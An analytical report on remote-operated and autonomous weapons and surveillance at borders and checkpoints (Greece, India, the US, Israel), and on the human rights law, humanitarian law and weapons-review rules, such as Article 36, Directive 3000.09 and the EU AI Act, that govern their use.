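In 2021 an Associated Press team photographed a police officer operating a long-range acoustic device, often called a "sound cannon", on an armoured vehicle at Greece's Evros river border with Turkey. The device can send speech a long way or emit noise as loud as a jet engine. It belongs in this comparison because it is a less-lethal device that affects people at a distance, in this case across the border. It is not a remote-controlled weapon station, since the officer was with the vehicle.

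The reports differ on whether Greek police were already using the sound devices against migrants. *EU embraces 'digital barriers' to deter migrants*, an Associated Press article in The Christian Science Monitor, describes police firing bursts of noise into Turkey. A few days later, police told the news agency AFP that they "plan" to use two such devices, according to Arab News' *Greek police plan high-decibel message to deter migrants* (2021). Both accounts could be accurate, because the Associated Press also described the new barriers as undergoing tests, so the bursts it reported may have been part of a trial.

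Neither account establishes how many people heard the noise or whether it injured them. Oxford Law Blogs' *Weaponizing Refugees at the Land Borders of Evros* (2021) relays press reports that the device causes pain, panic and disorientation, but these reports describe what it can do, not what happened on the river.

The surveillance towers nearby are unarmed. They have cameras, radar and heat sensors, and officials said they would alert regional police stations when people approached. These alerts can still affect the use of force by directing patrols to a particular place. AlgorithmWatch's *Greece is planning a €40m automated surveillance system* reports that the government wants to copy the system on its borders with North Macedonia and Albania.

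People harmed by the sound devices may also struggle to find out which force to complain about. Press reports cited by Oxford Law Blogs named both the police and the army as buyers, and Border Violence Monitoring Network's *Border surveillance in Evros* covers both forces' roles in the area. A person on the Turkish bank with hearing damage would first have to establish which force operated the device. The European Commission expressed concern in 2021, but it is unclear whether anyone independent inspected the devices or whether the police still use them.

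### Tear-gas drones at Shambhu

On 13 February 2024, farmers from Punjab tried to march to Delhi to demand guaranteed minimum prices for their crops. Haryana police stopped them with barricades at Shambhu, on the Punjab-Haryana boundary, and used tear gas. Udayavani's *‘Delhi Chalo’: Farmers try to break through road blocks* (2024) reports that drones dropped some of the tear gas shells. Protesters threw stones and, according to *Battleground Shambhu*, Sharma's report from the second day, flew kites to obstruct the drones.

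Police had planned this use of drones. DW's *India* cites Indian media reports that they had tested one at Shambhu before the march. Scroll, an Indian news website, reports that a Haryana police official said the drones came from DRIISHYA, a company set up by the state. The state therefore both supplied and used the drones, so any test by DRIISHYA would not have been independent of the government whose police dropped the gas.

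Haryana's drones also crossed into Punjab. Rediff's *Farmers' stir* (2024) reported that Showkat Ahmed Parray, the senior official of Punjab's Patiala district, wrote to his counterpart in Haryana to ask that the state keep its drones out of Punjab. Parray had no authority over Haryana's police. Many of the farmers had little say over them either, since they could vote in Punjab and in Indian national elections but not for the Haryana government.

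Haryana officials said they were stopping protesters from breaking through. Sharma quoted a senior official in Ambala, the Haryana district next to Shambhu, as saying that protesters had advanced behind a barricade taken from Punjab's police. That may explain why police used force at the barrier, but not why they sent drones beyond it.

The harm done by the drones is hard to separate from that done by other weapons. People's Archive of Rural India reports that a rubber pellet hit Davinder Singh Bhangu, a sociology student, in the left eye on the first day. A friend said they had been standing peacefully in a group. That injury came from an ordinary less-lethal weapon, not a drone. People who inhaled gas often could not know whether it came from a shell dropped by a drone or one fired from the ground. The reports of drone use at Shambhu date from February 2024, and it is unclear whether Haryana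 still keeps the drones ready for protests.

### Camera towers on the US–Mexico border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the civilian agency that includes the Border Patrol, runs a much larger system than any of these, but its towers have no guns. Sensors and software detect people and vehicles. The Markup (2024), citing a CBP presentation, described a proposed design in which software would also classify and track what it found before passing it to a person. Officials who call these towers "autonomous" mean that they search and follow without an operator, not that they use force.

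The US Government Accountability Office's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) gives both 803 and 830 as the number of surveillance towers deployed by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The first figure is probably right, because adding the 1,497 planned towers gives the agency's target of 2,300 by 2034. CBP expects about $1 billion for new towers and upgrades. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reported plans to add AI to 148 existing towers during the year. CBP's commissioner told Congress that four suppliers had passed an "autonomy test", according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*.

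GAO also found that the programme had operated since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets its cost, schedule and performance goals. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, decided in October 2025 to dissolve the office that oversaw such large purchases, but had restored at least part of it by May 2026. These findings concern how the government buys the towers. The programme's three main performance measures cover detection, availability and data transmission, but not how often a tower mistakes a resident for someone crossing illegally. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the towers also watch towns, backyards and school playgrounds.

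Proposals to arm machines at the border have so far had little result. Brinc, an American drone start-up, once promoted a "Wall of Drones" armed with stun guns. In its demonstration video, described by The Intercept (2021), an actor playing a migrant refuses to show identification, points a gun at the drone and walks away. The drone then fires a stun gun into his back, although he has threatened only the drone. Another Intercept report (2021) quoted a CBP intelligence agent who doubted that drones able to attack were a practical solution.

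CBP's rules could still matter if a later proposal for an armed drone or robot succeeded. The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* recommends that the agency's use-of-force policy bar drones and robots from using any force, even when an officer fully controls them. This would be stricter than a ban on autonomous weapons, because it would also rule out a drone-mounted stun gun fired by an agent.

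### Who runs the systems and who can inspect them

| System | Evidence and status | Who fires | Used against | Run by | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: remote-fired K-6 | Attempted use in 2020; army plans more remote-fired weapons | Soldiers, on a commander's order | North Korean guard post, but the gun failed | Army | United Nations Command inquiry; questions in parliament |
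| South Korea: SGR-A1 | Reported tests and deployment; current status unclear | Operator, according to the maker; others dispute this | No documented shot | Army | No published inspection |
| Turkey: armed towers | Plan in 2016; press reports of installation by 2019; current status unclear | Software under the plan; unknown in practice | No documented shot | Army | No published inspection |
| Greece: sound devices | Operated in 2021; current status unclear | Police officer in or beside the vehicle | Noise directed into Turkey | Police; army also a reported buyer | Journalists and rights groups |
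| India: tear-gas drones | Used in February 2024; current status unclear | Haryana police | Protesting farmers | State police | Journalists; written objection from a Punjab official |
| United States: camera towers | 803 in use; 2,300 planned by 2034 | Nobody, as the towers are unarmed | Surveillance of people and vehicles | Civilian border agency | Congress and its auditors; rights groups |

Armies run all the systems with machine guns, as they do in Gaza, while police and a civilian agency run the others. The most detailed public audit therefore covers the American towers, which are unarmed. No inspection of the Turkish towers, which might be able to kill without an operator, has been published. Six systems are too few to prove a general rule, and the American government may also find it easier to open its towers to auditors because they carry no weapons.

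Outside scrutiny is possible even under military control. South Korea's army let investigators into the guard post because the armistice had given another body a role there before the shooting. No published account of Turkey's towers describes a comparable supervisor. A civilian force may be no easier to inspect, since Haryana's police answered to the same state government that had set up their drone supplier.

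Weapons used at a border can affect people on the other side, a problem that changing the operator would not solve. Noise from Greek sound devices carries into Turkey, drones from the Indian state of Haryana flew over neighbouring Punjab, and a gun in the Korean DMZ can hit people on the northern side. The government on the other side may collect medical evidence and protest, but it cannot demand the operator's video or firing log. Even the United Nations Command, which could ask both Koreas for evidence, received a full account from only one.

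## The legal tests a shot must pass

A court judging a shot from a remote-controlled weapon must first decide which body of law applies. The law-enforcement rules require an imminent threat, while the rules on the conduct of hostilities let soldiers attack an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at that moment. The same killing can therefore be lawful under one set of rules and unlawful under the other. Neither set gives remote operators more freedom to fire than someone shooting in person.

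### Law-enforcement rules

The main standard on firearms is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). UN Human Rights' guidance on less-lethal weapons builds on it. Both apply to soldiers who do police work, such as stopping and arresting people at a checkpoint.

The United Nations' Basic Principles are not legally binding, but they influence how lawyers read the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that forbids arbitrary killing. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors whether states comply with the treaty. In *General comment No. 36*, its 2018 interpretation of the right to life, the committee wrote that all police operations should follow the principles, including those that soldiers carry out.

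Any use of force needs a basis in national law. The state must publish that law, and it must specify when officers may use each weapon clearly enough for people to foresee how it will apply. The Israeli army has not published its firing rules for the West Bank turrets or its orders at the Yellow Line, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Under the principle of precaution, commanders should plan operations to make force less likely, and officers should put off a confrontation if waiting endangers nobody. They must take special care with children, people with disabilities and others whom a weapon may hurt more. UN Human Rights also recommends shields, helmets and vests, because well-protected officers have less need of weapons. By the same reasoning, an operator in a distant control room should fire less often than a soldier in the street.

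Force is necessary only if no reasonable alternative appears available at that moment, and officers may then use only the minimum that will achieve a lawful aim. The likely harm must also be proportionate to the threat the person poses. Officers may not use force likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make a passively resisting person obey. For example, an operator could not lawfully fire a sponge-tipped bullet at a man for sitting down in front of a turnstile, even if he was disobeying an order.

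Under the United Nations principles, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning before firing, with enough time for the person to respond. They may skip these steps only if a warning would put them at undue risk, endanger someone else, or be clearly inappropriate or pointless.

Officers may fire to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may also fire to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger and is resisting or escaping. In every case, less extreme means must be insufficient, and officers may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Running away from a checkpoint does not by itself meet these tests, and the UN Human Rights Committee rules out potentially lethal force against an escaping suspect who poses no serious and imminent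 threat. A remote operator will usually have to show whose life the shot protected.

Further limits apply at protests. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 37 on the Right of Peaceful Assembly* (2020) says that police must never use firearms simply to disperse a crowd. It also objects to laws that reduce the decision to a generalisation such as "shoot for the legs". The Israeli orders that allowed shots at the legs of "main inciters" are open to the same objection.

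Police may use tear gas on a crowd only as a last resort, after a spoken warning and with time for people to leave. If the turrets at al-Aroub fired gas at protesters without warning, as residents said, their use failed this test. The committee added that a state is fully responsible for any remotely controlled weapon it uses at an assembly. It urged great caution because such weapons may escalate tensions. UN Human Rights also wants special constraints on remote force in police work.

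### Rules on the conduct of hostilities

These rules apply only in an armed conflict. Soldiers must distinguish military targets from civilians and may attack only the military targets. A civilian loses this protection while taking a direct part in hostilities, for example by firing at soldiers or laying a mine for an armed group. Supporting a group's cause, or walking through an area that an army has declared closed, is not direct participation.

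| Question | Law-enforcement rules | Rules on the conduct of hostilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may an operator shoot? | Someone who poses an imminent threat to life or of serious injury | An enemy fighter, or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Must soldiers try to arrest the person first? | Yes, if they can do so without endangering life | Not generally, although lawyers disagree |
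| Must they give a warning? | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Not to fighters; civilians whom an attack may affect should get one if circumstances permit |
| Whose injuries count in judging proportionality? | Those of the person shot, and of bystanders | Those of civilians nearby, weighed against the military advantage |
| What if the operator is unsure? | No shot without good reason to see an imminent threat | Treat the person as a civilian |

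"Proportionality" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Police officers must weigh the harm to the person they are aiming at, while soldiers attacking a fighter must consider only the expected harm to civilians and their property. An army spokesperson who calls a shooting "proportionate" may mean only that no bystanders were at risk.

Soldiers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that the target is what they think it is. An operator with a zoom lens, a second camera and time to wait can check more than a soldier under fire can, so the law requires more of that operator. The UN Human Rights Committee also wants states, as a rule, to disclose their criteria for attacking people with lethal force and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. By this standard, states cannot use an armed conflict to justify keeping all their open-fire rules secret.

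### Why occupation brings in both

An occupying army has to keep order among the people it governs, which is police work, and it may also have to fight armed groups in the same streets. Soldiers at a checkpoint might disperse stone-throwers in the morning, when law-enforcement rules would apply, and come under rifle fire in the afternoon, when the rules on the conduct of hostilities would govern their response.

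At borders where the force is not fighting an armed conflict, such as the Evros or the US–Mexico border, only the law-enforcement rules apply.

Lawyers disagree about how human rights law and the law of armed conflict fit together during a conflict. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gives priority to the law of armed conflict during hostilities because it is more specific. The UN Human Rights Committee treats the two as complementary and holds that the right to life still applies, including in occupied territory. The disagreement makes little difference in a gun battle, because the committee accepts that killing in line with the law of armed conflict is generally not arbitrary. It matters more when soldiers could arrest a person instead of shooting them.

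Under the committee's General Comment 37, law-enforcement rules govern force at a peaceful assembly even during an armed conflict, and civilians there keep their protection unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Much of the dispute over the 2018 fence protests was about whether those rules applied. Israel treated the protests as part of its conflict with Hamas, and its High Court accepted the open-fire orders as the state described them, while the UN commission of inquiry assessed most of the shootings under law-enforcement rules.

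The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019) shows that members also disagreed about a draft sentence that favoured capturing unarmed members of armed groups at an assembly over killing them. Gentian Zyberi supported it. Yuval Shany agreed that soldiers should try detention first but did not want the committee to address such a controversial subject. Andreas Zimmermann pointed out that, in the ICRC's view, armies may target group members whose continuing role is to fight. The committee left the sentence out of the published text.

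Israel's High Court had already taken a position partly in line with the draft sentence. In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, it held that soldiers may not kill a civilian taking part in hostilities if they can use less harmful means, such as arrest. The judges noted that arrest may be especially practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area.

Someone who crosses a line alone is not an assembly, so General Comment 37 does not settle which rules apply, and an army can more easily claim that it was conducting hostilities. But an order to shoot anyone who crosses would fail under the rules for both hostilities and law enforcement, because a person's location does not establish that they are a fighter or about to hurt someone.

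### Tear gas

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states from using tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. An army may therefore use tear gas on a rioting crowd but not on enemy soldiers in a trench, even though it may shoot those soldiers.

The main reason for this odd result is the risk of escalation. Soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot tell whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and may respond with a deadlier weapon. Armies have also used tear gas to drive people out of shelter in order to shoot them. Neither danger normally arises when police disperse a crowd.

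The ban on using tear gas as a weapon of war creates a problem for an army that classifies a protest as part of a war. If its soldiers are conducting hostilities against the crowd, they may not use the gas. If they are policing a riot that happens during a war, they may use it, but they must also follow the law-enforcement rules on firearms. A commander cannot consistently rely on police powers for the gas and on the law of war for the rifles when both are aimed at the same people doing the same thing.

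Israel has signed but not ratified the convention, so the convention alone does not fully bind Israel to its ban on tear gas as a method of warfare. The ICRC considers the ban part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

### What the UN committee wrote about autonomous weapons

In its 2018 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee raised concerns about autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It said states should not develop or use them "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6", which protects the right to life, and with other international law. This places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, without banning such weapons outright, so legal reviews and testing are important.

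The 2020 comment on assemblies is stricter but covers fewer situations. It prohibits police from using a fully autonomous weapon at an assembly, however well the weapon performs, if it can apply lethal force "without meaningful human intervention once a system has been deployed".

The draft covered "lethal or less-lethal force", but the final version mentions only lethal force. Christof Heyns, the South African lawyer who led the drafting, told the committee in November 2019 that it was not yet well placed to give detailed guidance on such weapons. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019), members agreed that autonomous weapons of either kind were not yet available but wanted the text to deal with future developments.

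This omission matters at checkpoints, where armies could present an autonomous turret with tear gas or sponge-tipped bullets as a safer option. A lawyer could argue that sponge-tipped bullets count as lethal force because they have killed people, but this would be harder to argue for tear gas. A June 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights opposed both lethal and less-lethal autonomous weapons at assemblies, but its recommendation carries less legal weight than the committee's interpretation of the covenant.

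General comments are not binding either. The UN Human Rights Committee, which issued General Comment 37 (2020), consists of 18 individual experts, and a state can dispute their reading of the treaty. However, the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give the committee's interpretations great weight. A lawyer for someone shot by an autonomous weapon at a protest could cite General Comment 37 as strong evidence of what the covenant requires, but would still need a court or other body with power over the state.

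### An unarmed teenager at a fence

Suppose a 15-year-old boy is walking towards a fence at dusk. He is 120 metres away and will reach it in 100 seconds at his current pace. An operator several kilometres away watches him on a heat-sensing camera. He is ordered twice over a loudspeaker to stop, but he keeps walking. The nearest patrol is five minutes away, and nobody else is near the fence. An armed group operates on his side of the fence.

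Under the law-enforcement rules, the operator may not shoot him, because he threatens nobody, and failing to answer a loudspeaker is not a threat. He will reach the fence 200 seconds before the patrol does, so the operator may feel the need to act now. But his reaching the fence endangers nobody, and soldiers can arrest him on either side of it. Meanwhile, the operator can repeat the warning, switch on a light and tell anyone nearby to stay away.

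Firing a sponge-tipped bullet at the boy would be unlawful too, because he is at most passively resisting and may not have heard the order. He is also well beyond the 50-metre effective range that INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights give for these rounds.

The rules on the conduct of hostilities lead to the same answer for a different reason. The operator has no evidence that the boy is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities, and when in doubt must treat him as a civilian. An armed group nearby does not change this.

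The operator needs several facts to make these judgements, and the camera supplies few of them:

| Fact | What the camera can show | Where else the operator could look |
|---|---|---|
| His position and speed | Both, with a distance reading | Ground sensors |
| What he is carrying | Perhaps a large object; a cold object under a coat may not appear | More light, or a patrol's closer view |
| Whether he heard and understood the order | Only that he did not stop | A different kind of warning, such as a flashing light |
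| Why he is there | Nothing certain | His own answer, or people who know the area |
| Whom he could hurt | Only people in the picture | Radio contact with patrols and nearby villages |
| Whether soldiers could arrest him | Little or nothing | The patrol's position |
| Whether he belongs to an armed group | At most, a face that software may match to a name | Intelligence files, which may be wrong |

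Not knowing whether the boy heard the order may be the most dangerous of these gaps, because on the screen a deaf boy looks the same as one who is refusing to obey. Human Rights Watch warns that people with hearing, speech or intellectual disabilities may be unable to respond in a way a weapon's software is designed to recognize, and that a blind person cannot react to a visual signal. A human operator has the same difficulty at this distance but can at least consider that the boy may be deaf.

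Different facts could change the answer. If the boy ran at a soldier with a knife, the law-enforcement rules would allow a shot if nothing less would stop him. If he buried a bomb for the armed group on a road that patrols use, he would be taking a direct part in hostilities, and the rules on the conduct of hostilities would allow an attack. The law-enforcement rules would allow a shot only if the danger were imminent. If soldiers could close the road and arrest him, they would have to do so.

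The two sets of rules differ most if the operator learns that the boy belongs to the armed group and that his continuing role in it is to fight. He is still unarmed and walking, so he threatens nobody and the law-enforcement rules forbid a shot. In the ICRC's view, the rules on the conduct of hostilities allow one, although some lawyers would require soldiers to try to capture him first.

A mistaken identity is therefore much more dangerous under the rules on the conduct of hostilities, because it could remove the last reason not to fire. Under the law-enforcement rules, an operator who wrongly believes the boy is a wanted fighter still has to wait for him to threaten someone. Face recognition that produces mostly false alerts, as in the earlier example, would be a poor basis for deciding to fire under the conduct-of-hostilities rules.

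### Whether an autonomous weapon could pass these tests

Bonnie Docherty, lead author of a 2025 report that Human Rights Watch produced with Harvard, expects states to use autonomous weapons in law enforcement and border control as well as in war (Human Rights Watch, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The report argues that such weapons would violate several human rights, including the rights to life, peaceful assembly and a remedy, though it acknowledges that soldiers and police also violate these rights, sometimes egregiously.

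Human Rights Watch's first argument about the right to life is that software could not reliably judge whether force is necessary. Software that recognises weapons in video may miss the tone of voice, facial expression and context that a police officer reads. People may also react to a machine with fear, which it wrongly classifies as a threat. The report cites a test in which an AI model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. Given more data, the model made the same error with more confidence.

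Defenders of the technology can reply that software improves, and that a machine should be compared with a real operator, who at dusk and from several kilometres away cannot hear the boy's voice or see his expression either. Programmers could also forbid a machine to fire until someone else comes under attack, since it has no life of its own to protect. These are good replies to the claim that a machine could never comply. But the machine would still have to recognise an attack, and General Comment 36 would require the state to establish that it could do so before using it.

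Human Rights Watch argues that proportionality requires a qualitative judgement that software cannot make, and that a machine lacks the compassion that restrains people. It acknowledges that a machine would not shoot out of anger or fear. A designer could respond by limiting the weapon in advance to less force than the law allows a human officer, but a fixed limit that is safe for a healthy adult could be fatal for a child whom the software did not recognise as one.

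Lethal force must also be a last resort, and according to the report, a machine is unlikely to be able to calm a standoff as a person could. One counterargument is that a machine can wait longer than a frightened soldier and connect the person to a human negotiator through its loudspeaker. This strongly supports keeping soldiers out of danger but gives less support to autonomy, because the negotiator could also decide whether to fire.

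On the right of peaceful assembly, Human Rights Watch points out that peaceful protesters may wear hoods or gas masks and carry mock weapons, and that violent and peaceful people often stand side by side. It doubts that software could tell someone who starts a fight from someone acting in self-defence. It also argues that people may stay away from protests if they fear an autonomous weapon will be there.

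The best reply is that human police also misread crowds and sometimes punish everyone for what a few people did. Tracking software might follow the one person who threw a stone, which could reduce the risk of targeting the people beside him by mistake, but it would not show whether he still posed a threat. The claim that people would be afraid to attend protests is plausible, but the report supports it mainly with expert argument, and a turret with a human operator might frighten protesters just as much.

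The report also cites a 2016 recommendation by Heyns and Maina Kiai, then both UN special rapporteurs, that could affect existing weapons. They wrote that officials at an assembly should stay personally in control of the "actual delivery or release of force". A strict reading would rule out a turret whose software times the shot after the operator pulls the trigger, while a looser one would require only that the operator can still stop the shot. The recommendation is not binding, but it shows why the delay between the trigger pull and the shot matters legally.

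Human Rights Watch also objects in the report on grounds of human dignity. It argues that a machine reduces a person to data and cannot understand the value of the life it takes, so the killing would be wrong even if the machine never made a mistake. Test results cannot settle whether this objection is right, but someone who cares mainly about outcomes can reply that victims would prefer fewer wrongful deaths, however the decision was made.

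On the right to a remedy, the report argues that victims would often have nobody to hold to account. An operator may be unable to foresee what the weapon will do, and a machine cannot be punished. But this right also includes compensation, which a state can pay without proving that any individual was guilty. Compensation does not replace prosecution for an arbitrary killing.

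## National approval, testing and reporting before use

The state that buys a weapon is the first to check it, before any court reviews a shooting. Between the purchase and the first shot, officials have at least seven chances to find a fault or refuse permission. Little is publicly known about how the Israeli army used these chances before and during the Hebron pilot.

| Check | What it should settle | What is public about the Hebron pilot |
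|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | Whether the law forbids the weapon, or some uses of it | No published review |
| Technical testing | Whether the weapon hits what the operator selects, and how it fails | No published results |
| Firing rules | When, at whom and after what warning an operator may fire | The army said it regulates the turrets like its other weapons, but published no text |
| Operator training | Whether operators know the law and the limits of the software | No details |
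| Authorisation of a trial | Who permits use on real people, for how long, and what would end it | A spokesman confirmed a pilot, without an end date |
| Notice to parliament | Whether lawmakers can question the decision | No known notice |
| Public reporting | Whether people facing the weapon know what it does and whom it has hurt | Answers to journalists |

The army may have carried out several of these checks in private. If so, no one else can tell how well it did them.

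### Article 36 and the states it binds

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, creates the main international duty to review weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that make them, so an army cannot simply rely on the seller's assurance. The article does not specify who should carry out the review, and it does not require the state to publish it.

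More than 170 states, including South Korea and Greece, have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, but Israel, the United States, Turkey and India have not. The ICRC argues that every state needs these reviews anyway, because a state cannot avoid using unlawful weapons without first finding out which ones are unlawful. That is sensible, but outsiders have no treaty article to cite against a state that has not joined the protocol and skips the review.

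The United States has reviewed new weapons since the 1970s under its own policy, which a defence secretary can change much more easily than a state can leave a treaty. The current rules require lawyers to check a weapon against all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

Israel has not published a comparable procedure. Its military lawyers may review new weapons routinely, but no published review covers the turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub. Human rights law is another basis for requesting a review. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee calls for strict independent testing of less-lethal weapons, including foam bullets, and mentions soldiers on law-enforcement missions. Israel disputes that its human rights treaties apply in the occupied territories.

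### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Article 36 makes no exception for less-lethal weapons, so an army that buys sponge-tipped bullets for use in a war has to review them. A force that buys the same bullets only for police work could argue that they are not a "means of warfare". The UN guidance on less-lethal weapons calls for a legal review before any purchase, but it is not binding. A review of the bullet alone would also miss the effect of mounting the weapon on a tower, which makes head hits more likely.

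The article does not mention software, so it is harder to tell when an update needs a review. The ICRC considers that a modification that alters a weapon's function calls for a new one. Under that test, an update that lets a turret suggest targets would need a review, but one that stops a screen from freezing would not. An update that improves tracking in poor light is less clear, because the function stays the same but operators may start firing at dusk, when they can see less of what a person is carrying.

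Moving a weapon from war to policing should also trigger a review, even if nobody alters the weapon. A heavy machine gun may be lawful against fighters but unsuitable for a checkpoint, where law-enforcement rules usually apply. Tear gas, by contrast, is lawful in policing but not as a method of warfare. If the Israeli army moved Roeh-Yoreh guns from the Gaza fence to West Bank settlements, as it planned in 2024, a review done for the fence would not establish whether the guns were suitable for a gate used by residents.

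### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The United States has the most detailed public rules on approving such weapons. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both lethal and non-lethal force, so it applies to a turret that fires sponge-tipped bullets. It excludes unarmed platforms, mines, and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

Three senior officials must usually approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, that the weapon stops or prompts for more input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that a monitoring system is in place. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

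A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review unless it has a mode designed to act autonomously. A turret like the one in Hebron, as its maker, Smart Shooter, describes it, would therefore be exempt from that review if the American military bought it. It would still need a legal review, realistic testing and trained operators, and officials would have to record why they considered it exempt. The exemption would depend on what the "automatic" setting in the company's brochures does. The turret would remain exempt if the setting only times the shot, but not if it can choose targets, even if soldiers never switch it on.

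Under the directive, exemption from senior review also depends on the type of target. An autonomous gun that defends a base against incoming drones or missiles under an operator's supervision can be exempt because it selects only objects, but a gun that autonomously selects people cannot.

The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments", and includes prototypes put to operational use. Under that definition, a turret that fires at real protesters has probably been fielded, even if its owner calls the deployment a trial. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The duties for modified semi-autonomous weapons are weaker. Lawyers must review planned modifications, and testers must check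 that new software has not damaged critical safety features.

The directive applies only to bodies within the Defense Department. On a plain reading, it does not cover CBP, the American border agency, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Soldiers operating an armed tower on the Mexican border would have to follow the directive, but Border Patrol agents operating the same tower would not. CBP's existing towers would not be covered in any case because they are unarmed.

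These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the letter concerned harm to Americans and allies. Just Security was less concerned about the rewrite and saw it as a chance to tighten definitions that people routinely confuse.

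A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the department to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records would help an investigator more than another statement of principle would. The repository would be especially useful for faults that hurt nobody the first time, such as a targeting lock that jumps to a bystander before the operator cancels the shot.

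Outsiders cannot easily check whether the current process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

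### The EU AI Act at the border

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its owner. The act can therefore apply when border police use tracking software developed by an army, but it does not cover a company's cameras if they are used purely for national defence.

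Under the act, most AI that authorities use in border control to detect, recognise or identify people is high-risk, except for systems that check travel documents. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public authorities must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

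The EU AI Act also relaxes some rules for border authorities. They register high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database. National or EU law can exempt them from the rule that two people must confirm a match from remote face recognition. The act's limits on live face recognition by police in public places do not cover border control areas.

On the Evros border, Greek police towers that use AI to detect people would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A sound device without AI would fall outside the act, even though it can injure people and the towers cannot. Cameras that the Greek army used only for defence would be exempt. Since both forces work in the area, the protection people get may depend on which purpose an authority states for the equipment. The act also has no rule on when an officer may fire, so even full compliance would not make a shot lawful.

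### Whether testing can keep up

No treaty sets a minimum performance standard for less-lethal munitions or the turrets that fire them. The UN guidance comes closest by calling for rounds to land within a 10-centimetre circle around the point of aim, but this measures precision against a target and does not show how often a round hits the head of someone who moves.

Testing for rare, serious errors takes many rounds. Suppose testers want 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 rounds aimed at the legs will hit the head. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of firing *n* rounds without a head hit would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 rounds. The testers would therefore need to fire about that many rounds without a head hit, at dummies that walk, turn and bend as people do. If a software update then changed how the turret tracks or times its shots, the earlier results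 might no longer apply.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN exchanges in June, argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. Engineers struggle to prove mathematically how such software will behave, so they rely on simulations and trials, which give only partial evidence of its behavior. If they cannot explain how the software reached a result, they may not find the cause of a failure. Even careful lawyers reviewing the weapon then lack the facts they need. The briefing also warns that data from one conflict may be a poor test of how the software will perform in another.

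The briefing covers decision-support systems, meaning software that helps people select targets or estimate civilian harm. It expressly excludes autonomous weapons and does not discuss checkpoint turrets. Its argument applies best to software that marks people for an operator or passes targets between sensors, and less well to software that only steadies the aim, because engineers can test that on a range.

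Supporters of fast adoption can argue that no test range reproduces a real street and that some faults will appear only in use. Human Rights Watch accepts gradual improvement, but not if trials on "real persons and objects" replace testing beforehand. That distinction is reasonable. A careful pilot could respect it by testing the system first, then deploying only the cameras, and allowing the weapon to fire only after the tracking had worked on real crowds for some months.

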